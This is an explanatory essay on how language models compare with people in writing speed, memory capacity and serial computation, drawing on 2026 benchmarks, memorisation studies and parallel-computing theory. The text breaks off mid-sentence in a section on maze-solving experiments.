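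Taalas, a Canadian start-up, builds a chip for one particular model. Willison reported in February 2026 that Taalas's version of Llama 3.1 8B generated 17,000 tokens a second. The model was a year and a half old, and Taalas had rounded its weights to between three and six bits.

### Writing many tokens at once

All these methods still produce text from left to right. *Diffusion* language models instead start with a row of blanks and fill in several on each pass. In one explanation that Willison quotes, the model fills in a tenth of the tokens on each pass, so ten passes complete the text. For a 250-token text, the model would produce 25 tokens each time it reads the weights.

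Diffusion models choose several tokens in each pass. Ma and Patterson note that this approach needs more arithmetic but doesn't add to the demands on memory, which suits chips whose calculating units are mostly idle. Willison recorded Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion at 857 tokens a second in May 2025, and its successor DiffusionGemma at 500 or more in June 2026. However, tokens chosen in the same pass can't depend on one another.

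### Speeds in 2026

Most services are much slower than these. IT之家's *报告称 2026 年国内大模型均价翻倍，每秒吞吐量也翻倍* (2026) gives figures from a Chinese government research institute that monitors commercial models. In August 2026, the Chinese models it tracked wrote 78 tokens a second on average, up from 38 over the whole of 2025. The foreign models averaged 113, up from 51 in December 2025.

The fastest services cost more or use smaller models. In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a version of GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware that writes up to 750 tokens a second. That is up to 14 times as fast as the standard service, which implies a standard speed of about 54. At the end of September, OpenAI added a fast version of its larger GPT-6 Astra, which reaches 300 tokens a second in its programming tool Codex, according to IT之家's *最高每秒 300 个词元* (2026). In November, EconoTimes' *Same-Rack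 Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) reported that the Chinese model reached 848 tokens a second on a rack of Nvidia chips, up from 596 on the same rack a month earlier.

| Model | Maker | Hardware or type | Tokens per second for one user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | OpenAI | Standard service | about 54 |
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast | OpenAI | Fast service | up to 300 |
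| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | OpenAI | Cerebras | up to 750 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | Nvidia GB300 rack | 848 |
| Mercury 2 | Inception | Diffusion model | 939 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | Cerebras | 981 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | OpenAI | Smaller model on Cerebras | over 1,200 |
| Ergo | Amazon | Trainium3SR | up to 2,200 |

Many of these figures come from the companies that sell the service, and "up to" means the best case. The figure for Mercury 2 comes from an independent source, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*, which listed Mercury 2 as the fastest model in July 2026, with the next at 436.

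Anthropic advertises its fast modes as a multiple of normal speed rather than in tokens per second. The fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6, introduced in February 2026, offered 2.5 times the speed for six times the price, according to Willison. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, offers up to 2.5 times the speed for twice the price, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Serving fewer users at a time on the same chips would produce this kind of trade-off between speed and price.

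Even 54 tokens a second is about 40 words a second, ten times as fast as an average adult reads, so someone who reads every word gains little from a faster model. More speed matters for text that nobody reads in full, such as a long program or the model's own intermediate reasoning.

### Reading a 100,000-word report

An average adult needs about 7 hours to read 100,000 words. Typing a 1,000-word summary at 120 words a minute takes another 8 minutes, not counting time to think about what to write.

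A model processes the report as about 133,000 tokens. OpenAI doesn't disclose the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the estimate for the reading phase uses Llama 3 70B on eight H100s. By Erdil's formulas, running the tokens through the weights takes about 1.9 × 10^16 operations, and relating each token to all the earlier ones takes another 2.3 × 10^16. At half their rated speed, the chips would finish in about 10 seconds. Writing the summary of about 1,330 tokens takes 25 seconds at 54 tokens a second and 2 seconds at 750.

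| | Person | Model at 54 tokens/s | Model at 750 tokens/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading the report | 7 hours | about 10 s | about 10 s |
| Writing the summary | at least 8 minutes | 25 s | 2 s |
| Total | over 7 hours | 35 s | 12 s |
| Total with 10,000 tokens of hidden reasoning | – | 3 min 40 s | 26 s |

The slower model is about 700 times as fast as the person, and the faster one about 2,000 times as fast. The faster model writes 14 times as fast as the slower one but finishes the whole job only 3 times as fast, because this comparison assumes that both take the same time to read. The real gap between the models could be larger or smaller, since a different model on different hardware would also read at a different speed.

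The last row of the table allows for hidden reasoning. Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and the user sees little or none of it. These tokens take as long to write as any others. At 54 tokens a second, 10,000 of them add three minutes before the first word of the summary appears.

*Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) treats the wait for the first token and the time between tokens as separate measures. The wait covers reading the prompt and any time in a queue, and a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In the Chinese monitoring figures, for example, writing speeds doubled while the average wait for the first token rose from 0.78 seconds in 2025 to 1.26 in August 2026 for Chinese models, and from 1.04 to 2.08 seconds between April and August for foreign ones. IT之家 attributes the increase to larger models, longer contexts and heavier use.

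Tokens per second also leaves out the time a model spends waiting for other programs. A model that searches the web or runs a test has to stop writing until the result comes back. Er reports that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast finished the tasks in GDPval, a set of realistic office jobs, 5.6 times as fast as the standard version. If it wrote 14 times as fast and nothing else changed, writing must have taken about 88% of the original time. The other 12% did not shrink, so it makes up nearly two thirds of the faster version's total time.

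High speed also doesn't help if the result is wrong. When Willison asked GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, it was much quicker than the full-sized GPT-5.3-Codex, but it drew something like an orange duck merged with a bicycle, while the slower model drew a recognisable pelican on a bicycle. A mistake in the summary of the report would be harder to spot. A person needs about 4 minutes to read the summary's 1,000 words, longer than either model takes to write them even with the hidden reasoning, and checking them against the report could take hours.

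## How much people and models can remember

A model that summarises a 100,000-word report has the full text available as it writes each word. A person who has spent seven hours reading the same report can think about only a few of its points at a time. But the person may remember the main findings a month later, while the model keeps nothing of the report after the conversation unless someone saves it.

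### A few chunks

*Working memory* is what a person can keep in mind and use at once. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested that people can hold about seven items, such as the digits 9 1 7 0 3 1 2. Nelson Cowan later put the limit at about four *chunks*. A chunk is a group of items that someone already knows as a unit. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example 911 007 101 123. Most people can't hold twelve separate digits, but someone who recognises 911 as an emergency number and 007 as James Bond's code can remember the first six digits as two chunks. Chunks can also contain other chunks. *The Emergence of Miller's Magic Number on a Sparse Distributed Memory* (Linhares, Chada and Aranha, 2011) describes how strokes make up letters, letters make up words, and words make up phrases and paragraphs.

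The two limits differ mainly in how much people can draw on what they already know. According to *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items*, the limit is three to five items when experimenters minimize grouping and the use of long-term memory, while Miller's limit of seven includes help from both. Silent repetition also helps. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment in which Chen and Cowan prevented such repetition, and people then recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a pair of words they had learned together.

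The limit also depends on the material. People can repeat about eight digits or six concrete words, but can remember only four or five colours, or one or two shaded cubes. Many psychologists now think the limit comes from attention, which can keep only a few memories active, rather than from a store with a fixed number of places. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* notes that psychologists still disagree about how to define and measure the limit.

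Four chunks in working memory can represent a lot of information. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master placed far more pieces correctly than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but had almost no advantage when the pieces were placed at random. The master's working memory was probably no larger than the beginner's, but years of practice had filled his long-term memory with familiar groups of pieces, and a single chunk could refer to a whole group.

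Memory champions use long-term memory in a similar way. Zheng and Meister describe a contest in which the record holder studied pages of zeros and ones for five minutes and then correctly recalled 1,467 digits. That is about 210 times Miller's seven, but he took in only about 5 bits per second.

### A million tokens

A context window can hold far more. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra's holds a million tokens, which is about 750,000 words. An average adult would need more than 50 hours to read that much.

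The model stores this text in its key-value cache. In each layer, it turns every token into two lists of numbers, a *key* and a *value*. The key determines how relevant the token is to later ones, and the value contains the information they will get from it. For each new token, the layer computes a third list, a *query*, and compares it with all the stored keys. It then adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query well. If a story mentions "the doctor" on page 40, the model can use this process to retrieve the doctor's name from page 2.

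Each layer makes several such comparisons side by side, in units called *heads*. The memory needed for one token is:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value, and the head size is the length of each list. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128, and usually stores each number in 2 bytes:

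2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes

Its full context of 131,072 tokens therefore takes up 43 gigabytes. The same text, about 98,000 words, would take up 0.6 megabytes as a plain text file. Each layer computes 64 queries per token, but groups of eight queries share the same keys and values to save memory. If each query had its own keys and values, the cache would take up 344 gigabytes.

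A long context also slows writing, because the chips have to read the whole cache as well as the weights for every new token. Eight H100 chips can together read 26,800 gigabytes a second. With one-byte weights, they need 2.6 milliseconds to read the model and another 1.6 milliseconds to read a full cache. Reading the full cache lowers the maximum speed for one user from about 380 tokens a second to 240.

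The effect is much worse when many people use the system. The chips can fetch the weights once for everybody, but each user has a different cache. After loading the model, eight H100s have 570 gigabytes of memory left, enough for the caches of 13 users with full contexts. Each user could get about 43 tokens a second, the same as each of the 1,100 users with short contexts in Davies and colleagues' calculation. But the system would produce only about 550 tokens a second in total, instead of 48,000.

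### Finding a fact and keeping count

A model may accept a long text without making good use of it. The simplest way to test this is to hide a fact in a long document and ask the model for it. Models can often pass by looking for words that appear in both the question and the text. NoLiMa, a 2025 test by Modarressi and colleagues, removes this clue. A question might be who has been to Dresden, when the text mentions only someone who lives next to the Semper Opera House, which is in Dresden. GPT-4o, then one of the best models, scored 99% on short texts but only 70% at 32,000 tokens.

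Newer models are much better at finding things in long conversations. In one test, a user makes eight very similar requests during the conversation, and the model must then reproduce the reply to one of them. In OpenAI's own tests on conversations of 512,000 to a million tokens, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% (*GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

Scores still tend to fall as the text gets longer when the task involves more than finding a passage. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports results for 26 models on questions about documents. All of them did worse at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000, by a median of 10.4 percentage points. Many also became more likely to invent answers about people or things that the documents never mentioned. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate rose from 42% to 54%.

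*LOCA-bench* (2026) shows a similar decline for agents, models that carry out tasks by using other programs. Most scored above 70% when the description of their surroundings took up 8,000 tokens, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 96%. Accuracy fell quickly as the description grew, but less so for the leading commercial models, which ended up two to three times as accurate as the open ones.

The wording of a question can matter as much as the length of the text. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, gave models lists of words about 128,000 tokens long and asked for short runs of neighbouring words that met some condition. Many models did well at finding one run in which every word contained certain letters. When asked for all such runs, most did much worse, although each list still had only one. Claude Opus 4.6 improved. Runs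 in alphabetical order were harder to find, because the model had to compare each word with the next instead of checking it alone.

The most useful test for a comparison with working memory comes from *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated 30 models on texts of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. In one task, a model reads about 100 tables, each with three balls hidden under five cups, followed by a long list of swaps such as "on table 58, swap cups 2 and 4". It then has to say where the balls on one table ended up. Only about one swap in a hundred concerns that table, and a person with pencil and paper could get the answer right. The text never states the answer, so the model has to apply the swaps in order.

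At 512,000 tokens, leading models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 scored almost perfectly at finding facts. On the cups task and two similar ones, they were often no better than a simple guess, and sometimes worse. One Qwen model tried to write out every swap on every table and used up its allowance of about 16,000 tokens after swap 817. Doubling the allowance helped little or not at all for the models Yen and colleagues tested this way.

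The researchers told the models not to solve these tasks with code. In ordinary use, a model could write a short program to track the cups, much as a person would use paper. The results also predate GPT-6 Astra. Still, the models could find almost any sentence in half a million tokens but often lost track of three balls, which suggests that a context window is more like an open book than like working memory.

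A model's maximum length can also overstate how much text it can use well. Llama 3.1 70B found 97.9% of the facts at 64,000 tokens but only 37.8% at 128,000, close to its limit. ProLong, a model with 8 billion weights trained for long texts, found 92% at 128,000. A model therefore needs training to use a long text, as well as a cache large enough to hold it.

### What a brain and a model can store

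Zheng and Meister estimate the capacity of human long-term memory in two ways. The first is to count synapses, whose strengths are thought to hold most memories. Describing the strengths of 10^14 synapses at about 5 bits each would take 5 × 10^14 bits, or roughly 50 terabytes. They think this far overestimates what people know, because it assumes that any combination of strengths would give a working brain.

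Their second estimate starts from how fast information gets in. At 10 bits per second, someone who learned day and night for 100 years and forgot nothing would acquire:

10 bits/s × 3.2 × 10^9 s = 3.2 × 10^10 bits, or about 4 gigabytes

The genome could add at most 0.8 gigabytes, from 3 billion bases at 2 bits each. Zheng and Meister point out that the total would fit on a thumb drive. They describe the learner as absorbing information like a champion card memoriser, but a champion's rate of nearly 18 bits per second would give 7 gigabytes. The higher figure hardly affects their conclusion that the brain has thousands of times more storage than it needs for what a person learns. The spare capacity may allow the brain to store memories inefficiently or in many copies.

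The second estimate works better for facts and events than for skills such as riding a bicycle, which involve many small adjustments people never notice. Zheng and Meister accept that unconscious signals could in principle bypass the limit, but say nobody has proposed a convincing way for this to happen.

The psychologist Thomas Landauer had already made a much lower estimate in 1986. He used experiments on how much people remembered after reading text or looking at pictures, and found that they retained around 2 bits per second of study. Over a lifetime, allowing for forgetting, this came to about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. His figure is consistent with the limit of 4 gigabytes, which assumes a person who never sleeps or forgets.

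For models, researchers can measure storage directly. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small models on strings of 64 random tokens. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits and each string carried 704 bits. Random strings have no grammar or meaning to learn, so a model can get better at predicting them only by memorising them. The researchers calculated how many bits they would need to write down the strings with and without the model's predictions, and counted the difference as memorised.

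As the number of strings grew, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.9 million weights memorised about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 strings. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average memorised per weight only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits, so most of the extra precision wasn't used for memorising.

These models had between 100,000 and 20 million weights, thousands of times fewer than the ones people use. Morris and colleagues also trained models with up to 1.5 billion weights on ordinary text, but used them to test whether someone could tell which texts had been in the training data. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights could remember about 32 gigabytes, but this is an extrapolation.

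Estimates of how much a model can store per weight vary with the method. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured about 2 bits per weight for made-up facts that a model saw 1,000 times each. At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights could store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the plausible range at 2 to 4 bits per weight, but *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives only about 0.8 bits for models memorising random labels.

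Two of Allen-Zhu and Li's results also relate to speed. Rounding weights to one byte did not reduce how much a model could store, but rounding them to half a byte cut capacity to 0.7 bits per weight. Heavy rounding makes a model write faster, but it may also make the model lose some of its rarer facts. Mixture-of-experts models offer a better tradeoff between speed and capacity. One with 32 experts used only 8.8% of its weights for each token but could store about three quarters as much as a model that used all of its weights.

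The table compares a person with a model that has 8 billion weights and learned from 15 trillion tokens of text, an example Morris and colleagues mention. It uses 1 bit per character for the training text, as it does for the typist.

| | Person | Model with 8 billion weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical storage | up to 50 terabytes | 16 gigabytes |
| Information received | under 4 gigabytes in 100 years | about 7,000 gigabytes in training |
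| Information retained | about 0.1 gigabytes (Landauer) | 2 to 3.6 gigabytes |

The last row is the weakest comparison, because it sets what people remembered in experiments against the most a model could store. The brain has thousands of times more physical storage than this model, yet the model probably retains more text than any person. Leading models are much larger. At 2 to 3.6 bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights could store 250 to 450 gigabytes.

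Even so, the 8-billion-weight model can't memorise most of its training text, which contains about 2,000 times more information than the model can store. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorised individual passages until they reached their capacity, and then began to learn patterns that also applied to text they had never seen.

### Learning something new

In a 1978 experiment, Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett had a teacher ask young children for "the chromium tray, not the blue one". The tray was olive green, and the children had never heard "chromium" used for a colour. After very little exposure to the word, some of them still remembered something about its meaning weeks later.

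Models need far more text to learn a language than people do. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text, set a limit of 100 million words because children hear fewer than that by about the age of 13. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens learns from about 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many. Reading them aloud at 160 words a minute, without stopping, would take over 130,000 years.

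The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because children also see and touch the things people talk about, can ask questions, and have brains that evolution has prepared for learning. A model also learns from its 11 trillion words much that no 13-year-old knows, such as the tax law of many countries and dozens of programming languages. But models seem to need many repetitions to store a fact in their weights. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database.

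Models can learn much faster from material in their context window. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like environments in which players have to discover the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline, and OpenAI quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt as saying that this was true on 96% of the levels. Astra can therefore work out new rules from little experience, at least in these environments. But its weights don't change while it plays, so it will have to discover the rules again next time unless it keeps a record.

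More examples do not always help a model learn from its context. Yen and colleagues tested models on tasks such as predicting a chess player's next move from a long record of earlier games. Some models improved as the record grew, but their performance usually fell again when it became very long. On a task with market data, one model found that the answer matched the last number in two of the examples, then applied this as the rule without using the other examples.

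People turn some of their experiences into lasting memories through a process called *consolidation*. The best-known evidence for it comes from Henry Molaison. In 1953, a surgeon removed most of his hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could still hold a conversation and remember much of his early life, but he could form almost no new memories of facts or events. Neuroscientists concluded that the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and that the cortex gradually takes over storing them, partly during sleep.

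In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly explained why a brain might benefit from having two memory systems. They pointed out that an artificial neural network that learns new material too quickly tends to overwrite what it learned earlier. A brain could avoid this by recording new events in one system and slowly mixing them with older knowledge in the other. Retraining a language model carries the same risk, and one common remedy is to mix old material in with the new.

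Since retraining is slow and expensive, most models remember new things by writing them down. When a context window fills up, many systems replace the earlier conversation with a summary, which may leave out why an attempted repair failed or how part of a program behaves. OpenAI's Codex now lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes instead and search the earlier conversation for details missing from them. Searching helps only if the model knows what to look for, just as written notes could help Molaison only if he remembered that he had written them.

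One advantage models have over brains is that anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them exactly. A model with 70 billion two-byte weights takes up 140 gigabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer in less than two minutes. The copy contains everything the original learned in months of training. At 10 bits per second, a person would need about 3,500 years to take in that many bits.

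Copies of a model can easily share notes on what they learn after they separate. But if developers retrain two copies on different material, merging the two sets of weights without losing anything is harder.

### Looking up instead of working out

A person who knows the multiplication table can answer "seven times eight" at once. Someone who doesn't can still get the answer by adding eights, but this takes longer. Memory often replaces calculation, so a slow thinker who remembers an answer can give it sooner than a quick thinker who has to work it out.

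Language models use a key-value cache to write faster. With a full context, Llama 3.1 70B running on eight H100s needs about 4 milliseconds per token with its 43-gigabyte cache. Without the cache, it would need roughly ten seconds, more than 2,000 times as long. Customers can also save a cache between requests, so that a model doesn't have to read the same report again for every question. OpenAI charges separate prices for writing to such a cache and reading from it.

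Perhaps the clearest example is the chess *endgame table*, which lists every position with a small number of pieces and the result if both sides play perfectly. Programs build it backwards. They first mark all the checkmates, then every position where the player to move can checkmate in one move. Next they mark the positions where every available move lets the opponent checkmate in one move, since the player to move has lost. They continue until they can't mark any more positions, and the remaining ones are draws.

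In 2012, researchers at Moscow State University completed tables for chess positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings. In one of these positions, a player can force checkmate in 549 moves. No human player could plan such a win. A program that examined every line of play would have to consider about 10^1,097 of them, even if there were only ten legal moves each turn. With the table, it can find a winning move in a few milliseconds. A computer still had to work through the long chain of dependent steps, but it did so years earlier, when the table was built.

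Storage limits how many chess positions a program can look up. In the widely used Syzygy tables, positions with up to five pieces take up about 1 gigabyte, those with six take up about 150, and those with seven about 18,000. There are about 420 trillion positions with seven pieces, so compression has already reduced the tables to less than half a bit per position. If the trend continues, the tables for eight pieces will need around 2 million gigabytes. A game starts with 32 pieces, so chess programs calculate their moves for most of the game and look up the answer only when a few pieces are left.

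## Why more processors cannot always replace speed

A program that builds a chess endgame table works in rounds. Within a round, it can mark trillions of positions in any order, so a thousand computers can share the work. But it can't start a round until it has finished the one before. To find a checkmate 549 moves away, it needs about 1,100 rounds, no matter how many computers share the work.

### Work and depth

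Computer scientists describe this kind of limit with two numbers. The *work* W of a computation is its total number of operations, and the *depth* D is the length of its longest chain of dependent operations. Blelloch and Maggs, in *Parallel Algorithms*, give the example of adding 16 numbers. Someone who adds them one at a time to a running total needs 15 additions in a row, so the work and depth are both 15. Eight people could instead add the numbers in pairs, then four of them could add the eight results in pairs, and so on. That still takes 15 additions, but the depth is only 4.

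If each of p processors performs one operation per step, the number of steps T has a lower limit:

T ≥ max(W/p, D)

The processors together perform at most p operations per step, so they need at least W/p steps. They also need at least D steps, because no operation in the longest chain can start before the previous one ends. (Amdahl's law gives a similar limit for jobs that people can speed up only in part.)

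Brent's theorem, which Blelloch and Maggs prove, shows that processors can come close to this limit by working through the computation level by level. If a level contains 10 operations, four processors need 3 steps instead of 2.5. Rounding up adds less than one step per level, so the total is at most W/p + D, which is never more than twice the lower limit.

Adding a million numbers in pairs takes 999,999 additions in total (the work, W), with 20 steps that must happen one after another (the depth, D). One processor needs about a million steps, a thousand need about a thousand, and half a million need 20. Any more processors would be idle. As a rule of thumb, Utrecht University's *Work & Span* says extra processors stop helping beyond W/D, which is about 50,000 here.

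The depth depends on the method as well as the problem. Suppose 1,024 people stand in a line, each knows only who is next, and all of them want to know who is last. Passing the name back along the line takes 1,023 steps. Alternatively, everyone could repeatedly ask the person they know, "Who do you know?", all at the same time, and remember that name instead. After one round, they know the person two places ahead, after two rounds four places ahead, and after ten rounds the person at the end. This takes about ten times as many questions but a hundredth of the time. Blelloch and Maggs call this technique *pointer jumping*, and it shows that a different method may shorten a chain of steps that looks unavoidable.

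Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) use Sudoku in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* to illustrate problems that more processors cannot speed up. A solver can fill in many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, but the blanks in a hard puzzle depend on each other. Suppose that 20 easy puzzles have 50 independent blanks each, and that one hard puzzle takes a chain of 1,000 deductions. The total work is 1,000 steps in both cases. A thousand people could fill in all the easy puzzles in the time of one step, but the hard puzzle would take them as long as it would take one person.

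They could also guess. If ten blanks have two possible digits each, 1,024 people could try all the combinations at once. Each further blank doubles the number of people needed, so 30 blanks would take about a billion. More processors can often replace depth in this way, but the number required soon becomes impossibly large.

### Problems without a shortcut

Liu and colleagues argue that many important problems in machine learning resemble the hard Sudoku, and that progress on them requires more serial steps. They call this the Serial Scaling Hypothesis.

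The definition of an inherently serial problem uses circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. A problem is *parallel* if circuits can solve it with a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n³, and a depth that grows no faster than some fixed power of log n. Otherwise it is *inherently serial*. For an input of a million bits, log₂ n is about 20 and its square is about 400, so a circuit might solve a parallel problem in a few hundred steps, while an ordinary program takes millions.

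The hypothesis assumes that some problems in P are inherently serial, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some power of the input's size. If the assumption is false, every problem in P has a shallow circuit, and the distinction between parallel and serial problems disappears.

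The main reason to believe that some problems in P have no shallow circuits is the existence of *P-complete* problems. A program can translate any problem in P into any of these, so a shallow circuit for one of them would provide shallow circuits for everything in P. One example is working out what a given circuit outputs for a given input. The obvious method is to evaluate the gates in order, and nobody has found a general way to skip ahead.

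A simpler example is a cellular automaton called Rule 110. It starts with a row of black and white cells and produces a new row from each old one. A cell is black in the new row unless it and its two neighbours all had the same colour, or only the left neighbour was black. With 1 for black and 0 for white, a single black cell grows like this:

| Row | Cells |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 00001 |
| 2 | 00011 |
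| 3 | 00111 |
| 4 | 01101 |
| 5 | 11111 |

All the cells in a row can change at the same time, but each row depends on the one before. The first 1,000 rows contain about 500,000 cells, so W is about 500,000 and D is 1,000. Mathematicians have proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation with a suitable first row. A general shortcut to row 1,000 would therefore also shorten every other computation that takes the form of such rows.

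A program can skip some rows by using a lookup table. A cell's colour ten rows later depends on 21 cells in the current row, so a table with 2²¹ entries, about 2 million, would let the program advance ten rows at a time. Advancing 20 rows at a time would take about 2 trillion entries.

Liu and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that a computer has to simulate every row in turn. Their definition of "inherently serial" excludes only very shallow circuits. If someone found a method whose depth grew with the square root of the number of rows, it could reach row 1,000,000 in about 1,000 steps, and the problem would still meet the definition.

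They believe that predicting the motion of many particles, making long series of decisions and answering mathematical questions are inherently serial too. The case for particles is strong, because colliding billiard balls can in principle also carry out any computation. The case for mathematics is weaker, because it relies on the similarity between a school word problem, in which some quantities depend on others, and a circuit that does arithmetic. Most school problems take only a few steps, so they don't show how much depth harder mathematics needs.

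These results apply to the worst case. A problem may be inherently serial in general even if most of the examples people meet have shortcuts. For instance, if Rule 110 starts with an all-white row, every later row is also white.

An approximate answer may also be good enough. A chess program that looks a few moves ahead and then estimates who is winning needs much less depth than one that plays every line to the end. But approximation doesn't always help. Liu and colleagues cite a proof that estimating the depth of a circuit's deepest gate with output 1 is P-complete, even if the estimate can be off by a factor of a thousand.

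### Why one pass is not enough

Nearly all leading language models are *transformers*, which have a fixed number of layers. A longer prompt adds calculations to each layer but does not add layers. Liu and colleagues use other researchers' proofs that a transformer with numbers of limited precision can solve, in one pass, only problems that circuits of constant depth can solve. Such a transformer therefore cannot solve any inherently serial problem in one pass.

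It probably also excludes some easier ones. A standard example is following five objects through a series of rearrangements, much like the balls and cups that leading models struggled with in 2026. A solver can combine the swaps in pairs, as with the 16 numbers, so the depth grows only with the logarithm of the number of swaps, but the number of layers stays the same. A model could instead memorise the outcome of every possible list of swaps. There are ten ways to choose two cups out of five, so lists of 20 swaps would take 10²⁰ entries.

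This result matters less for lists of realistic length. Combining a million swaps in pairs takes only 20 levels, and a model with 80 layers may have enough depth for that, though training might not lead it to such a method. The models in the 2026 tests could also write out their reasoning, so the limit on a single pass cannot fully explain their mistakes.

Keiblinger (2025), in *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models*, used a task that allows fewer shortcuts. A model reads a short program in which some instructions can jump ahead to a later line, depending on earlier results. The model can't tell whether an instruction will run until it has worked out the ones before it. Transformers did badly once the chain of instructions became long, and so did Mamba, a newer design that also reads in parallel. An LSTM, an older type of network, handled much longer chains even though it had only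 one layer.

An LSTM reads one token at a time and uses the result of each in processing the next, so its depth grows with the length of the text, but it reads slowly. With 96 layers, it would need nearly 13 million steps in a row to read a 133,000-token report, whereas a transformer with 96 layers needs 96. The transformer design lets language models read quickly but limits how deeply they can compute as they read.

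### How writing adds depth

Transformers can get around this limit by writing a chain of thought. Suppose a model has to follow 1,000 swaps of five cups and writes down the new arrangement after each one. The written arrangement becomes part of its input, so its lowest layer can start the next swap from a result that only the top layer had reached before. Each swap takes only a little calculation, but the final arrangement depends on all the earlier ones.

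The most layer steps a model can run in a row is the number of tokens it writes times its number of layers. If a model has 80 layers and writes 1,000 arrangements at five tokens each, it can run up to 400,000 steps in a row, compared with 80 if it answers at once. Theorists have proved that a fixed transformer can solve any problem in P, including the inherently serial ones, if the number of tokens it writes may grow as some power of the input size.

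The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. A long text can also have little depth if the model repeats itself or tries ten unrelated ideas one after another, because the later tokens hardly build on the earlier ones. Keiblinger points out that a model working on a computer for hours observes only part of what is happening there. If it hasn't kept a running record of which files have changed, for example, it has to reconstruct this from a long log before it can decide what to do next.

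Diffusion models also run many passes, each starting from the result of the last, but Liu and colleagues prove that many of these models don't gain depth from doing so.

These models learn to turn random noise into an answer by removing a little of the noise at a time. If they removed it perfectly in infinitely many tiny steps, their answers would follow exactly the distribution they were trying to learn. A theorem that Gen Li and Yuling Yan published in 2024 limits the error from using fewer, larger steps. Leaving out some slowly growing factors, the error is at most proportional to:

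d / T

Here T is the number of steps and d is the number of dimensions in which the answer can vary. If d stays the same as the problems get larger, so does the number of steps the model needs to be right more often than wrong. Each step is a pass through a network of fixed depth, so the total depth is fixed too. Several copies can then vote to make the answer reliable, with almost no added depth. A constant-depth circuit could therefore solve any problem that such a model solves. Further steps bring the output closer to what the network has learned, but they don't carry out a longer computation. For an inherently serial problem, the network can't learn to remove the noise accurately enough.

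The theorem has exceptions that matter for language. It doesn't apply if the answer gains dimensions as the problem grows, which may well be true of a model that writes long texts, such as Mercury 2. It also doesn't apply to a network trained poorly or for a different goal, which could in principle use its passes for any computation. Liu and colleagues point to older experiments in which diffusion models predicted text about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024. But ordinary text contains few long chains of reasoning, so they are a weak test.

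### One long chain or many short ones

A company with spare chips could run a thousand short chains of thought at once and take the most common answer, instead of waiting for one long chain. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches on a kind of maze. A model reads a randomly ordered list of connections between numbered points, which form two separate mazes with the same layout. Given a starting point and two possible exits, the model must pick the exit in the same maze as the start, so a guess is right half the time.

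In the simplest version, each maze is a single path. The researchers consider a solver that looks up the neighbours of one point at a time. For a path of 100 connections, 99 look-ups are enough to be certain, but a solver that makes only 49 is right exactly half the time. Taking a vote among many such answers is unlikely to help, because each one is no better than a coin toss. The researchers assume that language models work like this solver, and they support this assumption with experiments but don't prove it.

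The harder version has a series of junctions. From each one, a short path and a long path lead to the next junction, and a third path leads to a dead end. The researchers trained small four-layer transformers on the same number of tokens from three kinds of worked example, and tested them on mazes with five junctions:

| What the examples showed | Valid routes found |
| --- | --- |
| The shortest route | 0.0% |
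| A direct route, sometimes along the longer paths | 11.16% |
| A full search, including dead ends | 100% |

The model that had seen only shortest routes couldn't tell in advance which path was short, so it was in effect guessing. There are three ways to go from the start and four from each later junction, since one of them leads back. The chance of guessing the shortest route past d junctions is therefore:

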